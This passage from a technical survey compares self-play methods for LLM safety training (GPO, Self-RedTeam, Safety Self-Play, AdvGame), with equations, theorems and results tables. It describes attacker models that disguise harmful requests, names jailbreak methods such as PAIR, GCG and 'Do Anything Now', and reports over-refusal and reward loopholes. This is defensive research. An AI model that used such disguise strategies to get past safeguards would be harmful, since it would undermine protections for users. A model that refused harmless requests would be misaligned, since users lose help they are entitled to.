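$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\, \bar r_\theta(x) - R_{\text{div}}(x) \Big]$$

The responder $\pi_\theta$ is trained to raise the average reward $\bar r_\theta(x)$, which here is a classifier's probability that the answer is safe, and the generator $\pi_\phi$ is trained to lower it. The term $R_{\text{div}}(x)$ is large when a prompt differs from the generator's earlier prompts. The responder can't affect this term because it depends only on the prompt. The term rewards the generator for writing a new prompt, even if that prompt lowers $\bar r_\theta(x)$ somewhat less than a familiar one would. Zheng and colleagues calculate it from two measures of similarity to earlier prompts, one based on shared word sequences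 and the other on meaning.

The generator and the responder are separate copies of Llama 2, each with seven billion parameters. The generator rewrites harmful seed prompts. It first learns to do this from 20,000 examples that Zheng and colleagues made with Gemini 1.0 Pro, and then learns through the game to make the rewrites more damaging. The two models take turns, the responder for 200 steps and then the generator for 400, each training while the other stays fixed. Both use PPO, an older online reinforcement learning algorithm.

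A KL penalty keeps each player close to its own version from the previous round. Because this reference model changes every round, the responder can still end up far from where it started. The paper's formula for the generator gives the penalty the wrong sign, which would reward large changes, but Zheng and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep learning stable.

### What the convergence theorem covers

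Zheng and colleagues prove that the players approach a Nash equilibrium. They measure the distance to equilibrium as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the other stayed the same. After *T* rounds this distance is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The theorem is about an idealized algorithm that differs from the one in the experiments:

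| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Each round's update | finds the exact optimum | a few hundred steps of PPO |
| Starting point | every possible text equally likely | trained language models |
| KL penalty | grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ | a small fixed value |
| Final result | average of the policies from all rounds | policy from the last round |

The last row matters most for safety. In a zero-sum game, the players' latest strategies can circle the equilibrium while the average of their strategies approaches it. A responder might learn to resist requests disguised as fiction, lose some of that resistance while learning to handle coded language, and then have to relearn it. The last policy alone may therefore be weak against an attack that the generator has recently stopped using. The average policy would include all these stages, but to use it, a developer would have to store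 the model from every round and pick one at random for each answer.

The constant is also very large for language. It depends on the logarithm of the number of possible prompts and answers. With texts of up to 512 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the size Llama 2 uses) and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after more than four million rounds. Each round in the experiments took 600 training steps. Play may converge much faster in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a good responder after any practical number of rounds.

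### Why the generator settles on one prompt

Without the diversity term, the generator minimizes $\sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\, \bar r_\theta(x)$, a weighted average of the responder's rewards. This average is smallest when all the weight is on the prompt with the lowest reward, so at equilibrium the generator can write that one prompt every time. It gains nothing from being unpredictable, because the responder sees each prompt before answering. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same move.

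That would be a poor training set. To show how a diversity term prevents this, Zheng and colleagues analyse a variant that rewards the generator for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different prompts. The generator then minimizes

$$\sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\,\bar r_\theta(x) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathcal{H}(\pi_\phi), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi_\phi(x) \propto e^{-\bar r_\theta(x)/\gamma}$$

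Every prompt now keeps some probability, and lower rewards bring more of it. Suppose there are three prompts on which the responder averages 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| Strength of the entropy term | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.3 | Reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| γ = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| γ = 0.5 | 48% | 40% | 12% |

When γ is small, most of the training goes to the two weak spots, but when it is large, an eighth goes to a prompt the responder already handles well. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that the diversity reward they used in practice worked best at a moderate strength.

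Without the diversity reward, their trained generator did collapse. In one example, it rewrote a seed prompt about a drug and another about explosives into almost the same question about concealing a different crime. With the reward, the rewrites stayed on their original subjects.

### GPO's results

Zheng and colleagues measured the rate of successful attacks on the responder, using three collections of harmful prompts and a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

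| Responder's training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary preference training | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| GPO without the diversity term | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| GPO with the diversity term | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

The zero-sum game alone added little to ordinary preference training. On BeaverTails, the difference was about three prompts out of 700. Adding the diversity term cut the remaining failures by about a third to a half, so these results support a varied search for failures much more strongly than a search for the single worst prompt.

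The generator also became better at attacking other models. Zheng and colleagues had it rewrite the Anthropic prompts and tested the rewrites on three other models. The original prompts succeeded 16% of the time. Rewrites by a generator trained with the diversity term against a fixed responder succeeded 34% of the time, and rewrites by the GPO generator succeeded 49% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues tested only safety and left helpfulness to later work. This is a serious gap, because a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly on all four test sets. La Malfa and colleagues show that the problem comes from the game itself. If only harm counts and refusals are always safe, refusing everything is an optimal strategy for the responder, and an equilibrium can be completely unhelpful.

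### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which deals with this by including harmless prompts in the game. Self-RedTeam also uses a single model for both roles, with instructions saying which one to play. This saves memory and means the responder faces an attacker with the same knowledge and blind spots.

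The seeds are 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. Harmless seeds often resemble harmful ones; for example, a harmless seed asks for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes them. The generator rewrites harmful seeds to make the harm harder to recognize, and harmless seeds to look suspicious while remaining harmless. Half the seeds go to the responder without being rewritten, so only a quarter of its training prompts are disguised harmful requests.

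The generator and the responder both reason in writing before they produce a prompt or an answer, and neither sees the other's reasoning. The generator can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan, and the responder can consider the request's real purpose.

A classifier called WildGuard then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Write *h* for the reward that depends on harm and *f* for the reward that depends on refusal. The responder earns:

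| Responder's answer | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with no harmful content | *h* + *f* | *h* − *f* |
| Harmless answer without a refusal | *h* − *f* | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful answer without a refusal | −*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |
| Refusal that still contains harmful content | −*h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |

The generator earns the opposite reward, so it can win by getting a harmful answer or by provoking a refusal of a harmless prompt. Always refusing is no longer the responder's best strategy. But as a side effect, the table's rewards favour flat refusals over safe partial help, because a partial answer that avoids anything dangerous, given to a harmful prompt, earns *h* − *f*, no more than refusing a harmless prompt.

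Two further rewards are not zero-sum. The first gives each role a fixed gain for following the required format and a fixed loss for breaking it. The second rewards the generator if its rewrite has the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless. Without the second reward, the generator could turn every seed into a harmful prompt, and the responder would again have reason to refuse everything.

### Training two opposed roles in one model

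The learning algorithm resembles the online methods that compare each reward with an average. Liu and colleagues calculate that average and the standard deviation separately for each role, and they found this critical for good performance. A small example shows why. Let *h* = *f* = 1, and suppose the responder handles three harmful prompts correctly and fails on a fourth. Leaving out the other reward terms and the KL penalty, the advantages are:

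| | Reward in the three ordinary games | Reward in the upset | Advantages, roles pooled | Advantages, roles separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder | 2 | −2 | 1 and −1 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| Generator | −2 | 2 | −1 and 1 | −0.58 and 1.73 |

Averaging each role separately gives the successful attack three times the weight of an ordinary refusal for both roles, so learning concentrates on that attack. Averaging the roles together would give the two outcomes equal weight.

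Self-play also made the model worse at conversation, so Liu and colleagues added supervised training on 30,000 harmless prompts. The original model wrote both the target answers and the reasoning for them. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, self-play alone cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. The added training raised it to 38.1%, but also undid part of the safety gain, increasing the success rate of one set of disguised harmful prompts from 27% to 37%.

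### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that the responder is safe at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem uses simpler rewards than the actual training: an unsafe answer earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and other safe answers earn between 0 and 1. Let $V(\mu, \pi)$ be the average reward when generator μ plays responder π, and let $V(x, \pi)$ be the average reward on one prompt *x*. If $\mu^\star$ and $\pi^\star$ are in equilibrium, then for every prompt *x*

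$$V(x, \pi^\star) \;\ge\; V(\mu^\star, \pi^\star) \;\ge\; V(\mu^\star, \text{always refuse}) \;=\; 0$$

A responder that always refuses earns 0. The equilibrium responder can't gain by switching to that strategy, so it must already earn at least 0 on average. If some prompt brought a lower average reward than the equilibrium average, the generator would gain by writing only that prompt, which an equilibrium rules out. So no prompt, including those the generator never writes, brings an average reward below 0.

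The conclusion holds only on average, so it allows some unsafe answers. A responder that gave unsafe answers 40% of the time and earned 0.8 for each safe answer would average 0.08 and satisfy the inequality. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They obtain a guarantee for every answer by treating the game as sequential and requiring the responder to give its best reply to every possible prompt. If refusing earns at least 0, a best reply can't earn less. This requirement is demanding, because training has to produce best replies even to prompts that never come up in it.

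Under the rewards in the table above, a responder that refused every harmful prompt and safely answered every harmless one would earn the maximum, *h* + *f*, on every prompt. If the model can learn to do this, the same proof gives the stronger result that the responder earns the maximum on every prompt at equilibrium, so every answer would be correct by the judge's labels. A real model can't predict every label, and always refusing guarantees much less. With *h* = *f* = 1, it guarantees an average reward of 0, which a responder could also get on a harmful prompt by refusing half the time and complying the other half.

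The rewards for format and faithful rewriting also break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on what each player may do, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof depends on the strategy of always refusing, which is ruled out because one of their limits forbids the responder to refuse harmless prompts. Similarly, a generator that must stay faithful to its seeds can't switch to writing one prompt forever. The proof can be repaired by using a responder that refuses only harmful prompts as the fallback and by treating harmful and harmless seeds separately. But training penalizes violations of the limits rather than preventing them, so it only approximates this game.

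Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. They are somewhat encouraged that, by the end of training, the responder avoided harmful answers in almost every game. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so if WildGuard misses a kind of harm, a responder can produce it at equilibrium without losing any reward.

### Before and after, in five models

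Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1, one of which had already been modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. The table gives attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts from two collections, the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model answered, and the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
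|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

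The improvement is large and appears in every model. Part of it comes from safety training in general, since a responder trained on static attacks also improved, though usually by less on disguised attacks. The paper's headline figure, an up to 95% reduction in attack success, comes from undisguised harmful requests, which the ordinary Llama model already answered only 6.3% of the time.

The remaining failures better indicate how far the models are from equilibrium. More than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on every Qwen model, even though the seeds came from the same collection. At the equilibrium in the theorem, no prompt would work reliably. The responder's near-perfect record in training therefore shows mainly that it had learned to beat its own generator, which missed many of the prompts that still worked.

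Three automated attack methods, none of which the model met in training, provide a harder test because they adapt to the model under attack. PAIR revises a prompt after seeing each reply, AutoDAN searches for wordings by a process modelled on evolution, and X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Liu and colleagues report results for Qwen only:

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
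|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, which, like the training game, uses a single prompt. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded most of the time. Its success rate fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of only four of the 50 harmful requests tested. A worst-case argument applies only to the attacks that the game allows, and this game has only one turn, so La Malfa and colleagues extend it to longer conversations.

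The side effects appeared mostly in Llama. After training, the ordinary version refused about 6% of disguised harmless prompts, up from under 2%, and lost about three points on AlpacaEval. The version without refusals had answered nearly all such prompts before training but refused one in five afterward. Hidden reasoning and added supervised examples limited these refusals. When Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary Llama without either, it answered only 53% of disguised harmless prompts. Restoring the reasoning raised this to 85%, and adding the supervised examples raised it to 94%.

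Qwen maintained its AlpacaEval scores but scored lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows exact instructions about features such as length and format. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. When trained by self-play without hidden reasoning, it scored 79.9%, which suggests that most of the loss came from training the model to reason in a fixed format. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed for any of the models.

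### Replaying past failures

If the responder trains only on the latest attacks, it may forget how to handle earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this by storing failures and returning to them. Their method, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model in both roles. A language model grades each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and the rewards are

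$$r_{\text{generator}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{responder}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}$$

The generator's and responder's rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one. When the responder's reward falls below 0.5, the attack goes into a pool of attacks that the responder will face again. When the generator's reward falls below 0.5, the harmful goal goes into another pool so that the generator can try a new attack. A case leaves its pool once the model that did poorly on it gets a reward of at least 0.5.

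To decide what to replay, Wang and colleagues give each stored case *i* a priority:

$$(1 - \bar r_i) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on the case, $n_i$ is the number of times training has replayed it and *N* is the number of cases in the pool. The left-hand term gives priority to cases with low rewards, and the right-hand term to cases that have been replayed less often. In practice the right-hand term matters more. A stored case has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so the left-hand term is either 1 or 0.75. With 80 cases, about the size at which the pools levelled off, the right-hand term falls from 2.96 to 2.09 after one replay. Cases that have never been replayed therefore always come before those that have.

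Training Qwen2.5 7B reduced the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 78% to 2%. The rate fell to 5% without replay and to 4% with replay in random order. So most of the improvement came from the rest of the training, and replay removed more than half of the remaining successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues also plot the two players' rewards during training. Without replay, the rewards mirror each other around 0.5, and with replay both drift upward, which Wang and colleagues interpret as improvement in both roles. But the two rewards from each game add up to 1, so both averages can't rise over the same games. The curves with replay presumably include stored cases, on which each role can improve separately. The curves are therefore better evidence that the model solves its old failures than that both roles are getting stronger against each other.

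The training uses only harmful goals, so nothing in the reward discourages refusing harmless prompts. Afterwards, the models refused about a quarter of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. Models trained with the four other defences tested refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original models, so it isn't clear how much of the over-refusal the training caused. General ability also fell. Qwen's accuracy on school maths problems went from 91.6% to 87.2%, and Llama's from 84.5% to 75.3%.

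The 2% figure doesn't show that Safety Self-Play is better than Self-RedTeam, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the two and the papers' tests are very different. Before training, PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 80% of the time in one paper and 31% in the other.

Both methods also use a single model for both roles, a choice that other researchers dispute. Wen and colleagues and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argue that opposed goals interfere when they share one set of parameters. Liu and colleagues saw a possible case of this in Llama, which refused to write roughly a quarter of the attacks when it played the generator. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their system: splitting the roles between two models raised Qwen's average attack success rate from 2% to 6%.

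## Third view: give attacker and defender separate goals and separate weights

In Self-RedTeam, the generator gains what the responder loses, and both roles share one set of weights (the model's parameters). Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues reject both design choices in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (December 2025). Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and gives the generator its own goal.

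A system can give the attacker and defender separate weights without giving them separate goals, or the reverse. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train separate models but keep the safety rewards zero-sum. Each choice therefore needs its own evidence.

### Winning with gibberish

AdvGame trains the responder to help with harmless requests and to "deflect" harmful ones. A good deflection offers safe information on the same topic instead of the requested help. Gibberish is neither help nor deflection, so a zero-sum generator wins whenever it makes the responder produce it. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the generator's task too easy and leaves the responder poorly prepared for real attacks.

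Their instructions to the judge show how this could happen. The judge scores deflection from 0 to 10. Unreadable text and full compliance both belong in the lowest band, 0 to 2. A flat refusal belongs in the band from 3 to 5, and an excellent deflection gets at least 8. The scores below are invented to fit those bands, for four answers to a harmful request:

| Answer | Deflection score | Compliance score | Zero-sum generator earns | AdvGame's generator earns |
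|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Safe, informative deflection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |

On a harmful request, the responder earns the deflection score. A zero-sum generator earns the negative of that score, so it gains as much from gibberish as from a full harmful answer. AdvGame's generator earns the compliance score instead, so it has to obtain harmful help. On a harmless request, the responder earns the compliance score and the generator earns the deflection score. If the two scores always added up to the same total, AdvGame's rewards would be equivalent to zero-sum rewards. The difference comes from answers that score low, or high, on both.

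How a zero-sum system grades answers determines whether the objection applies to it. In Self-RedTeam, a classifier would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. On a harmful prompt, with both reward sizes set to 1, the generator would then get 2 for a harmful answer, 0 for gibberish and −2 for a refusal, so gibberish would fall midway between its best and worst outcomes. On a harmless prompt, gibberish would count as a correct answer and the generator would lose.

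*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) closes the loophole while keeping the rewards opposed. On harmful requests, the generator's reward is a harm score between 0 and 1, and the responder's reward is 1 minus that score. An answer gets a high harm score only if it is on topic and either harmful or detailed, so gibberish gives the generator almost no reward.

According to Wang and colleagues, zero-sum goals have the advantage of ruling out degenerate outcomes in which both players' rewards rise together. Swapped goals allow them. For example, AdvGame's judge may give a 6 or 7 to a deflection that leaks minor practical details, and the same leak could raise the compliance score. Comparing answers in pairs limits the problem, because the responder learns from whichever answer deflects better.

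### One model in both roles

Paulus and colleagues say that shared weights can mix up the two roles' goals, make the attacks less varied, or lead the generator to refuse to write them. They add that a model is unsafe to deploy as a responder if a suitable prompt can get it to write harmful attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in Self-RedTeam and recommend extra safeguards for released models, such as a standing instruction to refuse requests that match the attack-writing template. With separate models, a developer can release the responder and keep the generator private.

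The evidence that sharing weights causes refusals is weaker. Llama refused about a quarter of its attack-writing tasks in Self-RedTeam, but the three Qwen models refused at most 0.11%, although they shared weights too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse. Llama also refuses when the generator has its own weights. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama 3.1 often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on example attacks. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Separate weights help here because the generator can start from a model that refuses less.

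The opposed goals might still interfere during learning. Each role's rewards produce a gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights. La Malfa and colleagues compared the two roles' gradients by cosine similarity, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. On harmful prompts, the similarity for the shared part of the model was about −0.005, roughly one standard error from zero. They read the negative sign as a conflict built into self-play, but a result this small and uncertain is hardly evidence of one.

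A plausible reason for the weak conflict is that the two roles receive different instructions, so one model can learn to attack under one and defend under the other. However, the measurement comes from a single checkpoint in which each role had its own small set of added weights. A model that shares all its weights throughout training might behave differently.

Self-RedTeam's main protection against interference is to normalize advantages separately for each role. Liu and colleagues call this critical but publish no figures for training without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a related technique, which normalizes each kind of reward separately. Over three runs, an average of 21.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded with the technique, compared with 30.4% without it. The runs without it had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the difference could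 be chance. Their attacker and defender were also separate models, so the result is only indirect evidence about roles that share a model.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a generator that trains against a collection of different responders at once, which requires separate models. However, the only direct comparison of shared and separate models so far, in Safety Self-Play, favoured sharing.

### How AdvGame trains the two models

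Each seed *s* has a known class *c*, harmful or harmless. One training step handles it as follows:

1. The generator reads the seed and its class, reasons in writing, and produces two rewritten prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. A judge checks whether each rewrite is faithful to the seed's meaning. If only one is faithful, it automatically beats the other. If neither is, training skips the seed.
3. The responder writes two answers to each faithful prompt. It sees only the prompt.
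4. For each prompt, the judge compares the two answers. It prefers the better deflection if the seed is harmful and the more helpful answer if the seed is harmless.
5. The judge takes the winning answer to each prompt and compares those two by the opposite standard. The prompt whose answer wins becomes the generator's preferred example.

A seed with two faithful rewrites therefore yields four answers and three preference pairs, two for the responder and one for the generator. The judge sees the original seed and not the rewrite, so disguising the request cannot mislead it about the generator's goal. Bradley–Terry reward models give scores that aren't comparable across prompts. Step 5 avoids this problem because the judge directly compares answers to two different prompts against the same seed.

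Using the winning answers in step 5 makes the generator play against a slightly better responder than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this improved the final responder slightly.

Both models learn with DPO. The responder's loss is the standard DPO loss, applied to its two answers to each of the generator's prompts. The generator's loss has the same form, with the preferred and rejected prompts, $x_w$ and $x_l$, in place of answers:

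$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(x_w \mid c, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{gen}}(x_w \mid c, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(x_l \mid c, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{gen}}(x_l \mid c, s)}\right)$$

The models being trained don't write the training examples themselves. Averaged copies do, and after every step each copy moves toward the latest weights:

$$\bar\pi_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t + \gamma\,\pi_\theta$$

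The generator's copy follows the same rule. This is meant to keep one bad update from immediately distorting the next batch of examples. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which in this formula would take 95% of the copy from the newest model, so the copy would change almost as fast as the model itself. But they also call 0.95 a decay rate, which usually means that the old average keeps 95% of its weight. In that case the copy would reflect roughly the last 20 steps, which fits the stated purpose better.

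### Why the ideal responder ignores the generator

To find the equilibrium, Paulus and colleagues imagine a responder that can set its answer probabilities for every prompt separately. Its objective is a sum with one term per prompt:

$$\sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\,\Big[\bar r_\theta(x) - \beta K_\theta(x)\Big]$$

The generator's probability $\pi_\phi(x)$ only sets the weight of each term, so it doesn't change which answers maximize the bracket. For every prompt the generator might write, the best responder is therefore the exact solution from ordinary preference training, which depends on the reference model, the reward and β but not on the generator. Given this responder, the generator also has a single best strategy, and the two form the unique equilibrium.

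An ideal responder would therefore be the same whether it was trained on a fixed collection covering every prompt or against a hostile generator. Negating or swapping the goals would not change it either, since both changes affect only the generator. So the dispute over zero-sum goals is about how well real models learn during training. Adaptive prompts of any kind can help only because real models have limited capacity and see a limited number of examples.

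A small example shows the effect of limited capacity. Suppose a model can't distinguish a disguised request for malware from an honest debugging question, so it refuses both at the same rate *q*. It earns 1 for refusing the malware request and 1 for answering the honest question. If a share *m* of the prompts are malware requests, its average reward is

$$mq + (1-m)(1-q)$$

If the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, its best policy is to refuse everything when *m* is above one half and answer everything when it is below, so its behavior depends on the generator's mix of prompts. A model that could tell them apart would refuse one kind and answer the other whatever the mix.

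Training samples are also limited. With batches of 32 seeds, two rewrites per seed and at most 1,000 steps, AdvGame's responder trains on at most 64,000 rewritten prompts. It has to generalize from those to every other prompt, so it matters which prompts the generator writes.

The independence argument also has a gap. The reward depends on the seed and its class, but the real responder sees only the prompt, and Paulus and colleagues note that it has to infer the rest. Consider the prompt "How do I open a locked door without the key?" The generator could have written it from a seed about burglary or from one about being locked out. The judge would reward deflection in the first case and help in the second. If half the seeds are harmful, the chance that the prompt came from a harmful one is

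$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\phi(x \mid \text{harmful})}{\pi_\phi(x \mid \text{harmful}) + \pi_\phi(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If the generator writes this prompt three times as often from harmful seeds as from benign ones, the chance that the seed was harmful is 75%, and deflection is usually the better choice. If the proportions are reversed, deflection is usually the worse choice. The best response to an ambiguous prompt therefore depends on how often the generator writes it from each kind of seed, even for a responder with unlimited capacity. AdvGame rewards its generator for making each class look like the other, which encourages such prompts. The faithfulness check rules out only some of them.

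### Results against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B. Higher is better in every row except the attack rows, which give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
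| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| IFBench | 29.4% | 25.9% | 30.7% |

"Do Anything Now" prompts tell the model to play a character without restrictions. TAP works like PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once. GCG uses the model's weights to find strings, often unreadable, that break the model's defences. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

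AdvGame was far safer against readable attacks, including the two adaptive ones, PAIR and TAP. It had no advantage against GCG, a kind of attack the game never includes. It kept most of its usefulness overall, but it refused slightly more harmless prompts, and its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1% to 64.5%.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clear. HarmBench attacks succeeded against AdvGame's Llama 7.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for Self-RedTeam, but "Do Anything Now" attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time. The model answered only 69.9% of disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.8% before training, so separate weights didn't prevent over-refusal. Paulus and colleagues suspect that Llama was too weak a generator to write enough convincing harmless prompts.

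### What the comparison holds equal

The Qwen models started from the same weights, trained on seeds from the same collection, and faced the same tests, but nearly everything else differed. AdvGame used DPO, averaged copies and a 32-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in pairs. Self-RedTeam used online reinforcement learning and a seven-billion-parameter safety classifier. AdvGame had up to 768 processor-hours available (48 hours on 16 graphics processors), while Self-RedTeam took about 12 (three hours on four processors of the same type).

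The version of Self-RedTeam matters too. Paulus and colleagues used a released Qwen checkpoint, and its scores suggest that it was the version with added supervised training, which gives up some safety for better conversation. Liu and colleagues had tested other versions on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Version of Self-RedTeam | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | *27.8%* | *86.4%* | *33.4%* |
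| Hidden reasoning and supervised training | 16.1% | 48.9% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 37.3% | 31.7% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 7.6% | 31.8% | 20.7% |

The version with neither addition cut successful HarmBench attacks by two thirds and lost less than two points on AlpacaEval. It would have been a stronger baseline for AdvGame. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the previous table, because the two papers graded answers differently, as their different scores for the original model show.

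For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model from the public code. It answered 72.8% of disguised harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs. The two original Llama models scored almost the same on this test, so the retrained model may not represent the method fairly.

### Which changes made the difference

Paulus and colleagues also changed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen2.5 7B:

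| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" attacks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Frozen generator | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
| Judge scores answers singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5% |

The frozen generator had learned only to produce output in the right format. Continuing to train it halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The pairwise judge and the averaged copies mattered much more. Without averaged copies, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, despite its separate weights and swapped goals. That test may combine two effects, because AdvGame also uses the averaged responder as its finished model.

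Averaging doesn't always help. When Paulus and colleagues added it to the GRPO version, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 14.9% to 33.6%. DPO can learn from examples written by an older model, whereas GRPO seems to need fresh ones.

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, since both score answers singly and use online reinforcement learning. It did only slightly better on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%), but much better on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%) and PAIR (15.0% against 37.2%). It also answered fewer disguised harmless prompts (93.6% against 98.4%). Separate weights or swapped goals may account for some of the improvement, but the judges and computing budgets also differed. None of these papers trains all four combinations of shared or separate weights and negated or swapped goals with everything else equal, which would be needed to tell how much each change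 contributed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for one of the four, separate weights with opposed rewards. They trained a Qwen2.5 7B responder against a generator of the same size, and the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 18.8% to 8.1%. With a 14-billion-parameter generator it fell to 4.7%, matching AdvGame's figure, although the tests for the two methods again gave the original model very different scores. Training used GRPO and was stable in every version tested, whereas Paulus and colleagues reported instability. The training's success depended partly on preparing the generator first. When both models started untrained, the responder quickly learned to stop the generator's weak attacks and had little left to learn from.

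## Fourth view: let the model write all its own prompts

In eva, GPO and AdvGame, the generator rewrites prompts that people collected beforehand. In several newer methods, the generator instead invents tasks from a short instruction or a page of ordinary text, and the most common rule rewards it for tasks that the responder gets right about half the time. The argument for this view is that the responder's answers show how hard a task is, so nobody has to gather prompts or guess which ones will be useful.

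### Why half right is the target

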